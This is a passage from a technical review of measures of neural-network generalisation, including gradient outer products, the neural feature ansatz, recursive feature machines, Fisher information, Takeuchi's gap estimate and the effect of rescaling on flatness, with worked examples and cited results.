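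The closest thing to a survey of large models is *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024), which examined many openly available models, most with over a billion parameters. Models in which successive layers stretch the same directions scored higher on a public leaderboard, and this alignment tracked the scores better than parameter count did. This result concerns the directions in which the Jacobians stretch, not how much they stretch, so it does not show whether models with a smaller input trace generalise better.

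### Tasks that need a sensitive function

A low trace is useful only if the function also fits the data. Dherin and colleagues found that very deep networks start training close to the zero function, so their geometric complexity is near zero before they have learned anything. Fitting the data requires a minimum sensitivity. If a function's values differ by 1 at two inputs a distance r apart, its slope must reach at least 1/r somewhere between them.

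That floor depends on the task. Small changes to the pixels of a photograph rarely change what it shows, and Novak and colleagues interpret their correlation as reflecting this property of natural images. They warn against extending it to problems such as weather forecasting, where small differences can matter. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) studies the path-star task, in which a model must find the path to a target in a small graph. Changing the one token that names the target changes the whole answer, so a model that ignored such changes would fail.

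A preference for low sensitivity can therefore lead a network to learn the wrong function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained transformers on noisy bit strings and found that they tended to learn the function that scores best on noisy data, even where it differs from the true one. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) concludes that the preference for simple functions helps networks on average but depends on design choices, above all the activation function, and may hurt their performance on some tasks. Hahn and Rofin expect transformers to generalise well only to the extent that real data have bounded sensitivity.

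## What the trace leaves out: the directions in the gradient outer product

The trace adds up the squared slopes in all directions, so it can't show how they are distributed. Suppose the inputs have 100 independent standard normal coordinates. The function 10x₁ has the gradient (10, 0, …, 0) everywhere, so its expected gradient outer product has a single non-zero entry, 100. The function ‖x‖²/2 has the gradient x, so its expected gradient outer product is the 100 × 100 identity matrix. Both functions have an input trace of 100, but 10x₁ varies along one direction and ‖x‖²/2 varies equally along all of them.

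### Eigenvalues, eigenvectors and effective rank

Let G be the expected gradient outer product and z a vector of length 1. The slope of the function along z is the inner product of z with the gradient, and the mean square of that slope is zᵀGz. If v is an eigenvector of G with length 1 and eigenvalue λ, then Gv = λv and vᵀGv = λ, so each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope along its eigenvector. The eigenvalues add up to the trace. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which a small change to the data moves the output most, on average.

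For the two-unit network of the first section, G is [[4, 1], [1, 0.5]]. Its eigenvalues are about 4.27 and 0.23, so one direction accounts for 95% of the trace. That direction is the leading eigenvector, about (0.97, 0.26). It tilts away from the first coordinate axis because of the off-diagonal entry, which *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) interprets as the average similarity between the derivatives with respect to the two coordinates.

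Effective rank expresses this concentration as one number. Several definitions exist, and a simple one divides the trace by the largest eigenvalue. That gives 1 for 10x₁, 100 for ‖x‖²/2 and about 1.05 for the two-unit network. Multiplying a function by a constant changes the trace but not the effective rank, so effective rank avoids the problem of logit scale.

A function's averaged gradient outer product can have a high effective rank even if the function is steep in only one direction at each point. For example, the gradient of ‖x‖²/2 is x, so its direction changes with the input, and the average covers every direction. The 10 to 15 sizeable stretching factors found at individual inputs to a CIFAR-10 network therefore don't imply that its averaged matrix has a low effective rank.

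### Why few directions can mean fewer examples

A multi-index function depends on its d input coordinates only through r combinations of them, with r much smaller than d:

f(x) = h(Ux), where U has r rows and d columns.

*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) lists other names for the same idea, including functions with "active subspaces". By the chain rule, the gradient is Uᵀ∇h, so it lies in the space spanned by the rows of U. The expected gradient outer product therefore has at most r non-zero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors span that space unless h is constant along some direction in it.

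Knowing that subspace makes learning much easier. A cubic polynomial in 100 variables has 176,851 coefficients, while one in two variables has ten. But the gradients are those of the unknown function, and estimating them well is usually as hard as learning the function.

However, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that even a poor predictor can be enough to recover the relevant directions. They studied kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, on inputs whose coordinates are each +1 or −1. If the target is a polynomial of degree p*, accurate prediction takes about d to the power p* examples, but the leading r eigenvectors of the predictor's AGOP recover the relevant subspace with about d to the power p + δ, for any δ between 0 and 1.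 Here p is a degree at which the target's lower-order terms already involve every relevant direction.

If d = 100 and the target has degree four, with a quadratic part that involves all the relevant directions, then the subspace emerges at somewhat more than 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, while accurate prediction needs 100 million. Once the subspace has emerged, one can project the data onto its r directions and learn h there. The theorem assumes that r and the degree stay fixed as d grows, and that the relevant directions spread over many coordinates.

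### The neural feature ansatz

Neural networks may find such directions by themselves and build them into their weights. For a layer with weight matrix W, the quantity zᵀWᵀWz = ‖Wz‖² measures how strongly the layer stretches the direction z. The neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer) relates this matrix to the AGOP. It comes from Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, which the journal *Science* published in 2024. They proposed that in a trained network WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP of the network's output with respect to that layer's input. Each layer would then amplify directions according to their influence on the output. Later papers allow a power,

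WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)ˢ for some s > 0,

which keeps the eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to the power s.

The evidence is strong for fully connected networks. On four tasks from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found correlations of 0.970 to 0.998 between the entries of the two matrices in the first layer. On 121 classification tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. The experimental setup somewhat favoured the ansatz, because the first layer started near zero and the tabular comparison subtracted the initial weights. Beaglehole and colleagues also report high correlations in convolutional networks, vision transformers and GPT-style language models, but lower ones early in training and with large initial weights.

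Unlike the trace, the directions also show what a network relies on. One of the CelebA networks recognised lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but the diagonal of its AGOP was largest at the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in every test picture with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66 points, compared with 27.22 points when they replaced the eyes.

Part of the correlation is automatic. By the chain rule, the AGOP at a layer's input is WᵀKW, where K is the AGOP with respect to the layer's output before the nonlinearity. If K were the identity, the ansatz would hold exactly. Beaglehole and colleagues measured the automatic part on the target x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁. They used cosine similarity, which is the inner product of the two matrices' entries divided by the product of their Frobenius norms. It was 0.93 in the trained network and dropped to 0.53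 when they gave K random eigenvectors but kept its eigenvalues.

Training must therefore align K with W, which gradient descent can do through its weight updates. Each update to W is a sum of terms, and each term is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by the layer's input and a factor from the loss. K is the average outer product of these gradients, so the updates tend to favour the directions in which K is large.

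### Recursive feature machines

If the AGOP captures what a network learns, a method without any hidden layers should benefit from it too. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this with the recursive feature machine (RFM), which gives kernel regression a way to learn directions:

1. Start with a matrix M equal to the identity.
2. Measure the similarity of two inputs x and x′, for example as exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)/L), where L sets the range. Let S hold the similarities between all n training points. Compute the coefficients α = (S + nλI)⁻¹y from the labels y, where λ penalises large coefficients. The prediction for a new input is the sum of its similarities to the training points, weighted by α.
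3. Compute the gradient of this predictor at every training point and average the outer products.
4. Replace M with the AGOP raised to a power s, usually 1/2.
5. Go back to step 2, and after a set number of rounds keep the predictor that does best on validation data.

If the AGOP is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, its square root has entries 10 and 1. Squared differences in the first coordinate then count ten times as much as those in the second, so points that differ mainly in the second coordinate become close neighbours, and the next fit can average over them.

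The gains on tabular data are modest. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy over 120 datasets of 85.10% with feature learning, compared with 83.71% for the same kernel without it. Researchers have since used RFMs to monitor and steer AI models, according to *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026).

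A stacked version alternates the AGOP step with layers of random, untrained features. In *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) found that after 18 such layers the representations of each CIFAR-10 or MNIST class had gathered almost at a single point, as in neural collapse. Multiplying by the square root of the AGOP caused all of the tightening within classes, and the random features partly undid it.

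Whether RFMs fail can also depend on the exact choice of training data. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, trained them on addition modulo 61 using every pair (a, b) except the pairs (a, a), which served as the test set. This training set was symmetric, containing (b, a) whenever it contained (a, b), and test accuracy was 0%. Moving one random training pair into the test set broke the symmetry and raised accuracy to 98% with a Gaussian kernel. A quadratic kernel needed 200 such moves to reach 91%.

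### Where the ansatz fails

Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the guess with an identity that must hold once training with weight decay has converged. Let hᵢ be the layer's input for example i, and let λ now be the strength of the weight decay, which adds (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss. At convergence the derivative of the total loss with respect to W is zero, so

λW + (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢhᵢᵀ = 0,

where δᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Multiplying from the left by Wᵀ turns δᵢ into the gradient of the loss with respect to hᵢ, and therefore

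WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ.

The Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT) uses the product of a loss gradient and the layer's input, whereas the average gradient outer product (AGOP) uses the product of an output gradient with itself.

To separate the two, the same paper constructs the target 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Each input is the point (1, 1, 0, 0), except with probability 0.00001, when it comes from a grid of other points. At (1, 1, 0, 0) the gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP lies mostly in the first two coordinates. The network still has to fit x₃x₄ on the rare points, which takes much larger weights on the last two coordinates. After training, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for FACT and below 0.068 for the AGOP.

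No realistic dataset looks like this, and on ordinary data the two matrices usually agree. Boix-Adsera and colleagues explain this agreement for a common family of kernels by showing that both matrices sum the same outer products over pairs of training points, with weights that grow with the similarity of the pair. An RFM that uses FACT reaches 85.22% on the 120 datasets, almost the same as with the AGOP. But FACT correlates poorly with WᵀW for most of training and becomes accurate only near the end, so it describes the finished weights better than it explains how they form.

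Another difficulty is that the correct power s can depend on the network's depth. Tansley and colleagues prove that s should be 1/L for a network of L linear layers without nonlinearities. The proof assumes that training follows the gradient continuously and starts from balanced layers, meaning that WₗWₗᵀ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ for neighbouring layers. Such training preserves the balance. The AGOP of this network is W₁ᵀ…W_LᵀW_L…W₁, which reduces to (W₁ᵀW₁)ᴸ when the balance condition is applied repeatedly to the innermost product, so W₁ᵀW₁ equals the AGOP raised to the power 1/L. The popular choice s = 1/2 is therefore correct for these networks only when L = 2. With weight decay, the layers become balanced over time even if they did not start that way.

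For ReLU networks they give a counterexample that fits on one line. The function relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) has the weight matrix W = I, so WᵀW is the identity. If the data fall equally often in all four quadrants, the expected gradient outer product is

¼ [[2, 1], [1, 2]],

whose eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4. No positive power makes them equal, so exact proportionality is impossible. The cosine similarity is still 0.89, though, or 0.97 with s = 1/2. The example refutes the ansatz as an equation but hardly touches the looser claim of high correlation.

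Adding a third hidden unit with weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero changes WᵀW to [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and the ansatz then holds exactly with s = 1. The new unit does not change the network's function, so it does not change the AGOP, which depends only on that function. WᵀW also depends on how the network represents the function.

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, show how much freedom this leaves. Because relu(t) − relu(−t) = t, two opposed units can represent any linear function. Two units along the first axis give 2x₁, and so do four units along the diagonals:

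relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(−x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₂ − x₁) = 2x₁.

Both networks have the gradient outer product [[4, 0], [0, 0]], but in the diagonal network WᵀW is a multiple of the identity. With four or more units there are infinitely many such exact fits. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent from small initial weights turns every unit towards the target's axis. This preference cannot be identified from the loss or the gradient outer product, which are the same for every exact fit. It does not affect the generalisation gap, because the networks compute the same function, but it limits what we can learn about hidden representations from the AGOP.

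### When AGOP updates miss the relevant subspace

An RFM has to fit a predictor before it can take gradients, and with too little data that predictor contains almost no signal. In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) find that for a quadratic multi-index target with fewer than about d² examples, the share of the AGOP-transformed features' energy in the relevant subspace vanishes as d grows. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for quadratic terms begins just above the same scale. The negative result doesn't cover the AGOP an RFM normally uses, which is averaged over the predictor's training inputs.

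The saving that Zhu and colleagues found also depends on low-degree terms that involve the relevant directions, and some targets have no such terms. Dandi and colleagues consider a target that is a quadratic function of hidden features, which are themselves of degree q in the input. Kernel regression needs about d to the power 2q examples before its predictions improve, and the analysis suggests the same limit for stacked RFMs.

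Their alternative uses no predictor and takes the leading eigenvectors of the average of y·zzᵀ, where y is the label and z the current representation. With d = 100, q = 2 and ten hidden features, it finds the features with about 100,000 examples, ignoring constants, while kernel regression needs 100 million. The AGOP is therefore not always the most sample-efficient way to find useful directions.

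### Directions and the generalisation gap

No published comparison appears to show that effective rank, or any other spectral quantity of the gradient outer product, predicts the generalisation gap better than the trace does. To show this, such a quantity would have to predict the gap better than the Jacobian norm on something like the 2,160 CIFAR-10 networks that Novak and colleagues compared.

Effective rank alone is unlikely to predict generalisation. Every linear function with one output has an effective rank of 1, even if it fits random labels perfectly. Such a fit is possible when the inputs have more coordinates than there are examples. It may need large weights, which increase the trace but not the effective rank.

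Alignment with the target's relevant subspace is more informative, but measuring it requires knowing the target. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, trained networks to imitate a known teacher network, using an optimiser whose step size doesn't shrink with the gradient. The training loss oscillated for thousands of steps, and in some runs its average stayed flat or rose while the leading AGOP eigenvectors kept turning towards the teacher's subspace. In six of the configurations, projecting the weights onto those eigenvectors and refitting the last layer reduced the training loss by a factor of about 5 to 11. So the directions held information that the loss curve did not show, but the experiment did not test whether they predict the generalisation gap.

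A model can have the same AGOP as its target and still fit it badly. Tansley and colleagues note that adding a large constant to the target leaves its AGOP unchanged but ruins the fit. A close fit can also come with a very different AGOP. For example, the function x₂ approximates the target cos(100x₁)/10 + x₂ to within 0.1 everywhere. If x₁ is spread evenly between −π and π, the target's AGOP has diagonal entries of 50 and 1, while that of x₂ has 0 and 1, so their leading directions are perpendicular.

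## The trace over weights: Fisher information, gradient variance and the problem of rescaling

The weight trace measures the response to small weight changes. Training on a different sample would have produced slightly different weights, so the trace should be related to the generalisation gap. The connection depends on which gradients one averages, and researchers use several matrices with similar names.

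### Four matrices of weight gradients

For a classifier with class probabilities p, the weight gradient of the cross-entropy loss is g = Jᵀ(p − y), where J is the weight Jacobian of the logits and y is the one-hot vector for the correct class. With two classes and a single logit f, this becomes (p − y)∇f, where p is now the probability of class 1 and y is 1 or 0.

The two-unit network of the first section can serve as such a classifier. Its outputs of 3 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 0.953 and 0.881 for class 1. The table gives the traces of four matrices for this network, once with both true labels equal to 1 and once with the second label changed to 0.

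| Matrix | What it averages | Trace, labels 1 and 1 | Trace, labels 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer product of output gradients | JᵀJ | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Fisher information F | ggᵀ, labels drawn from the model's probabilities | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Empirical Fisher C | ggᵀ, true labels | 0.053 | 2.34 |
| Centred gradient covariance S | (g − ḡ)(g − ḡ)ᵀ, true labels, ḡ the mean gradient | 0.015 | 1.25 |

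The weight trace in the top row involves no labels. For F, averaging (p − y)² over labels drawn from the model gives p(1 − p), so the squared gradients 9 and 6 are multiplied by 0.045 and 0.105. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) describes the case with more classes, where F averages the outer products over all "would-be" labels, weighted by their probabilities. C uses only the true label, and changing one label multiplies its trace by 44.

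Despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not an estimate of F. In *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) show that the two can differ even with unlimited data, and they avoid the name. C and S are equal wherever the average gradient is zero, as it is on the training set at a minimum of the training loss.

For squared loss, F equals the average of JᵀJ if the model treats its errors as Gaussian noise of variance 1. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), K(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ, compares two inputs through their weight Jacobians. Because JᵀJ and JJᵀ have the same trace, the weight trace of a single-output network is the average of K(x, x) over the data. For the two-unit network, the kernel matrix is [[9, 4], [4, 6]], so the weight trace is the mean of 9 and 6, which is 7.5.

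*Faster Adaptive Optimization via Expected Gradient Outer Product Reparameterization* (DePavia, Cruzado and colleagues, 2026) also uses the name "expected gradient outer product", but for a matrix that averages the outer product of the loss gradient over randomly drawn weight settings instead of over data. The paper uses the matrix's eigenvectors to rotate the weights' coordinates so that optimisers such as Adam converge faster. The matrix does not measure the complexity of a trained network.

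### The Hessian of the loss

Sharpness usually refers to the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the weights. For cross-entropy, differentiating g once more gives

H = F + E[Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇²fₖ],

where fₖ is the logit of class k. The second term shrinks as the predictions approach the labels, so F approximates H near a minimum with low loss.

For ReLU networks, the traces of H and F agree except where a unit switches. Away from those points, the network is linear in the weights of any one layer, so the second derivative of a logit with respect to a single weight is zero and the extra term has a zero diagonal. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) treats H and F themselves as equal for these networks, but this overlooks the mixed derivatives between layers. In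 the two-unit network, for example, the derivative of f with respect to both v₁ and the first entry of W is x₁.

Thomas and colleagues measured all three matrices in five small architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), shrinking the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels to make exact computation possible. Early in training, H was poorly aligned with F and C. Later all three became closely aligned, with F and H similar in size and C larger. C was then roughly a multiple of F, but the multiple varied, and F and C could differ greatly even when the training loss was low.

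### Takeuchi's estimate of the gap

In 1976 the statistician Kei Takeuchi derived an estimate of the generalisation gap that uses both H and C. Let L be the expected loss on new data, with its minimum at the weights θ*, and let L̂ be the average loss on n training examples, with its minimum at θ̂. The gap splits into three differences:

L(θ̂) − L̂(θ̂) = [L(θ̂) − L(θ*)] + [L(θ*) − L̂(θ*)] + [L̂(θ*) − L̂(θ̂)].

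The middle difference averages to zero because θ* does not depend on the sample. Each of the other two is the difference between a loss at its minimum and the same loss a small step δ = θ̂ − θ* away. Near a minimum the loss is approximately quadratic, so each is about ½δᵀHδ, and their sum is about δᵀHδ.

It remains to find the typical size of δ. The training gradient is zero at θ̂, so its value at θ* must be about −Hδ, and therefore δ ≈ −H⁻¹∇L̂(θ*). This gradient is an average of n independent terms with mean zero and covariance C, so its own covariance is C/n. The covariance of δ is then H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n, and the expected gap is

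E[δᵀHδ] = Tr(H · H⁻¹CH⁻¹)/n = Tr(CH⁻¹)/n.

We can check the formula exactly by estimating the mean of d-dimensional data with the loss ½‖x − θ‖². Here H is the identity and C is the covariance of the data. With 10 dimensions, a variance of 4 in each, and 100 examples, the formula gives 10 · 4/100 = 0.4, which is the true expected gap. If the model's probabilities match the truth, then C = H and the estimate reduces to d/n, the number of weights divided by the number of examples. Akaike's older information criterion uses this correction, which would give 0.1 in the example.

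The Hessian appears inverted, so with the noise C held fixed, a sharper minimum has a smaller gap, contrary to the usual preference for flat minima. Strong curvature keeps the weights close to θ* whatever the sample. In practice C tends to grow with H, so neither matrix alone determines the gap.

The derivation assumes a single minimum, an invertible Hessian and many more examples than weights, and large networks violate all three assumptions. Most eigenvalues of their Hessians are close to zero, so Thomas and colleagues had to discard the small ones before inverting the matrix.

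Even so, in their experiments with a one-hidden-layer network trained on 2,000 SVHN images, the estimate followed the generalisation gap more closely than parameter count or input sensitivity did, both as the layer grew wider and as they randomised more of the labels. Across their larger collection of networks, it was also a much better guide to the gap than the trace of H alone. However, they computed the matrices on test data. Anyone with labelled test data can measure the gap directly, so the result supports the formula more as an explanation of the gap than as a way to predict it.

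Thomas and colleagues also use the comparison to criticise the input trace. Summing the squared slopes in all input directions treats every direction as equally likely to differ between training and test data, but real data vary mostly along a few. Also, if the test set were identical to the training set, the generalisation gap would be zero whatever the input trace.

### The trace ratio and its missing factor

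Inverting H is impossible for a large network, so Thomas and colleagues also tried the ratio Tr(C)/Tr(F), which needs only average squared gradient lengths. If C = αF and F has k non-zero eigenvalues, the ratio equals α, while the trace of CF⁻¹ over those k directions equals kα. In their tests, the ratio worked best for large generalisation gaps and overestimated small ones.

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, put the factor back in a form that allows for weight decay. For weight decay of strength λ they define the soft rank of F as

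Tr(F(F + λI)⁻¹) = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of F. Each eigenvalue far above λ counts as nearly 1, and each one far below it as nearly 0. Eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.001 with λ = 0.01 have a soft rank of about 2.08. Raising the largest from 10 to 1,000 increases the trace from about 11 to about 1,001, but the soft rank barely moves. The estimate of the gap becomes

(1/n) · (Tr(C)/Tr(F)) · soft rank of F.

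Under assumptions that Shoham and colleagues checked empirically, the trace ratio equals the model's mean squared error divided by its average uncertainty. For a calibrated model, whose probabilities match the actual frequencies, the ratio is 1, and the soft rank alone gives the gap for large n and small λ. An overfitted network makes almost no errors on its training data, so the ratio there tends to zero, but confident mistakes on new data make it very large. In the two-unit classifier, the ratio is 0.10 when both labels agree with the predictions and 4.5 when one does not. The ratio therefore cannot be estimated from training data, at least once the network has overfitted.

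They can supply the soft rank. Shoham and colleagues trained three small architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying the training-set size, learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They computed each measure on training data only, then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the networks' order by that measure with their order by generalisation gap. The correlation is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones.

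| Measure, from training data | Kendall correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank of F | 0.84 |
| Soft rank, diagonal of F only | 0.68 |
| Trace of F | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue of F | 0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.84 means the soft rank ordered 92% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the trace. This is strong evidence that the size of F is the wrong thing to measure in these networks. Some of the soft rank's advantage may come from the weight decay in its formula, since weight decay affects the gap directly and the trace contains no information about it. The networks were small enough for exact computation, and the correlation fell as overfitting increased.

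### Penalising the Fisher trace

The Fisher trace, Tr(F), at the end of training correlates only weakly with generalisation, but keeping it low during training may still help. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2021) found that when networks were trained with a small learning rate, Tr(F) often rose sharply within the first few epochs and the networks later generalised poorly. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the early value of Tr(F) correlated with final test accuracy across learning rates.

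They then penalised the trace directly with a Fisher penalty. For each example in a batch of B, they drew a label from the model's own probabilities. They averaged the B loss gradients and added a constant times the squared length of that average to the loss. With these labels, each example's gradient has mean zero, because p − y does. The cross terms between examples therefore vanish on average, and the expected squared length is Tr(F)/B. To save time, they recomputed the penalty's gradient only every ten steps.

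In the main test, they trained networks with a learning rate 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one to see whether a penalty could recover the lost test accuracy. For comparison, they also penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

| Network and data | Best rate | Small rate | Small rate, input penalty | Small rate, Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.67% | 52.57% | 52.79% | 56.73% |
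| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86% | 36.86% | 45.26% | 49.87% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.94% | 71.32% | 75.68% | 79.66% |

The Fisher penalty more than made up the loss in all three. The input penalty usually helped less, although it did better on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with 58.68% against 57.05%. With the best learning rate and data augmentation, the Fisher penalty still raised accuracy from 59.82% to 65.08% for VGG-11 and from 54.70% to 60.00% on TinyImageNet, but it made almost no difference in two of the five settings.

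Jastrzębski and colleagues changed the trace deliberately, so their result is better evidence of a causal role than a correlation would be. However, it concerns the course of training more than the finished network. The penalty had to start early to have its full effect, and it worked partly by slowing the learning of wrongly labelled examples more than that of correctly labelled ones. The penalty worked about as well with labels drawn uniformly at random instead of from the model, so the benefit does not depend on penalising exactly the Fisher trace.

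### Infinitely wide networks

In the limit of infinite width, the weight trace does not change during training. In a suitably scaled, very wide network, each weight moves so little that the network behaves like a linear function of its weights, with a fixed weight Jacobian. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) derives from this that the neural tangent kernel (NTK) stays constant throughout training. *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (2019) points out that for squared loss the trace of the Fisher information equals the trace of the NTK. Such networks can still generalise, so generalisation does not require the trace to change during training.

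An infinitely wide network's kernel stays constant during training and depends on the architecture, the scale of the initial weights and the inputs, but not on the labels. The network therefore has the same weight trace whether it is trained on true or random labels, although the generalisation gaps are very different. The kernels of practical, finite-width networks do change during training, and with cross-entropy loss F also depends on the predicted probabilities. But the infinite-width case is still a counterexample to any general law in which the weight trace alone determines the gap.

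This objection does not apply to Takeuchi's estimate, because C depends on the labels. Naganuma and colleagues argue that the estimate should work best near the infinite-width limit, where training has a unique solution, as in a linear model. They trained more than 5,000 networks and, for each architecture, compared the gap with Tr(C)/Tr(F), computed on validation data, across training settings. The table gives the rank correlations and the number of weights per training example for some of the architectures.

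| Network | Data | Weights per example | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-layer ReLU | shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| 3-layer linear, skip connections | shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 6-layer ReLU | MNIST | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.90 |

In the larger networks, the traces of C, F and H did not individually correlate with the gap, so the ratio carries information that no single trace does. The infinite-width explanation is less well supported. Naganuma and colleagues used the number of weights per example as a rough measure of closeness to the limit and did not measure whether the kernels stayed constant. The linear network with skip connections (direct links that bypass a layer) showed a high correlation despite having only 0.02 weights per example. The derivation of the estimate also assumes far more examples than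 weights, but most of the high correlations come from networks with far more weights than examples.

### Rescaling the two-unit network

The weight trace has another defect, which the input trace does not share. If we multiply W by 10 and divide v by 10 in the two-unit network f(x) = v·relu(Wx), the factors cancel because relu(10z) = 10·relu(z). The network still computes the same function, so its input trace stays at 4.5 and its generalisation gap does not change.

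The weight gradient is very different. The derivatives with respect to v are now ten times larger, and at (1, 1) they contribute 20² + 10² = 500 to the squared length, up from 5. Those with respect to W are ten times smaller, so their contribution drops from 4 to 0.04. The second input gives 400.02. The weight trace rises from 7.5 to about 450. For a general factor a it is

4.5a² + 3/a²,

which can be made as large as one likes.

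Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved the corresponding result for the loss. Multiplying one layer's weights by a and dividing the next layer's by a leaves the network's predictions unchanged on every input, but it divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by a² and multiplies the second layer's block by a². Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian therefore has equivalents whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large.

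Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays nearly constant. This definition fails in the opposite way, because it makes every minimum infinitely flat. The equivalent networks form an infinitely long curve through weight space, and the region around that curve has infinite volume.

The examples of Dinh and colleagues refute the claim that networks generalise only if they are flat. Flatness may still help compare networks produced by ordinary training, because training rarely leads to such unevenly scaled weights. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) rescaled trained networks by hand and then continued training. The rescaling left the function unchanged, but the large gradients could then move stochastic gradient descent away from it.

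Shoham and colleagues object that the argument does not apply when training includes weight decay. Rescaling by 10 raises the sum of squared weights in the two-unit network from 7 to about 500, so weight decay would undo it. The sum is smallest at a ≈ 0.8, where the weight trace is 7.6. This objection works for plain ReLU networks but is weaker with batch normalisation, which standardises the values a layer passes on. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* notes that multiplying the weights before the normalisation by any positive number then leaves the function unchanged, with no other adjustment needed. Weight decay therefore keeps pushing towards smaller weights and larger gradients even though the function stays the same.

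Rescaling does not change the full Takeuchi estimate, Tr(CH⁻¹), because it turns H into DHD and C into DCD for the same diagonal matrix D, and the factors of D cancel in the trace. The trace ratio is nearly unaffected as long as C is close to a multiple of F. In the two-unit classifier with both labels equal to 1, rescaling by 10 raises both traces more than sixtyfold, but their ratio only rises from 0.102 to 0.105.

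A single trace can be made invariant to rescaling by taking its smallest value over all rescalings, as *Minimum sharpness* (2021) does for the Hessian. The result depends on which rescalings are allowed. In the two-unit network, the smallest weight trace is 7.35 when a single factor applies to the whole layer and 7.07 when each hidden unit has its own factor.

### The Fisher–Rao norm

Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, looked for a measure that depends only on the function. Their starting point is an identity for ReLU networks without additive constants. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number c multiplies the output by c. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 shows that the weights of that layer, each multiplied by its derivative and added up, give f(x). Summing over K layers of weights gives

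⟨θ, ∇f(x)⟩ = K f(x),

where θ contains all the weights. At the input (1, 1), the two-unit network has the weights (2, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1). Their inner product is 6, which is twice the output of 3.

The squared Fisher–Rao norm is θᵀCθ, or θᵀFθ if the labels come from the model. Since C is the average of ggᵀ, this is the average of ⟨θ, g⟩², and the identity turns it into

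K² E[⟨∂ℓ/∂f, f(x)⟩²],

where ℓ is the loss. No weights remain on the right-hand side, so two networks of equal depth that compute the same function have the same norm. For the absolute loss |f − y| the derivative is 1 or −1, and the squared norm is K² times the mean squared output. In the two-unit network that is 4 · (9 + 4)/2 = 26, before and after rescaling.

On CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that the norm stayed roughly constant or fell as they widened networks with two hidden layers. As they randomised more labels, it tended to rise and fall with the generalisation gap. In one comparison, the norm rose from 22.7 with true labels to 36.0 with random ones. The product of the layers' spectral norms rose by nearly the same proportion, from 136.7 to 205.6, so the new norm separated the two cases only slightly better.

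Making the norm invariant means that it no longer describes sensitivity, because it depends on the outputs at the data points and not on how steeply the function changes between them. Suppose two networks of equal depth fit labels of +1 and −1 almost exactly, one with true labels and the other with random ones. Under the absolute loss, both have a squared norm of about K² on their training data, however much their generalisation gaps differ.

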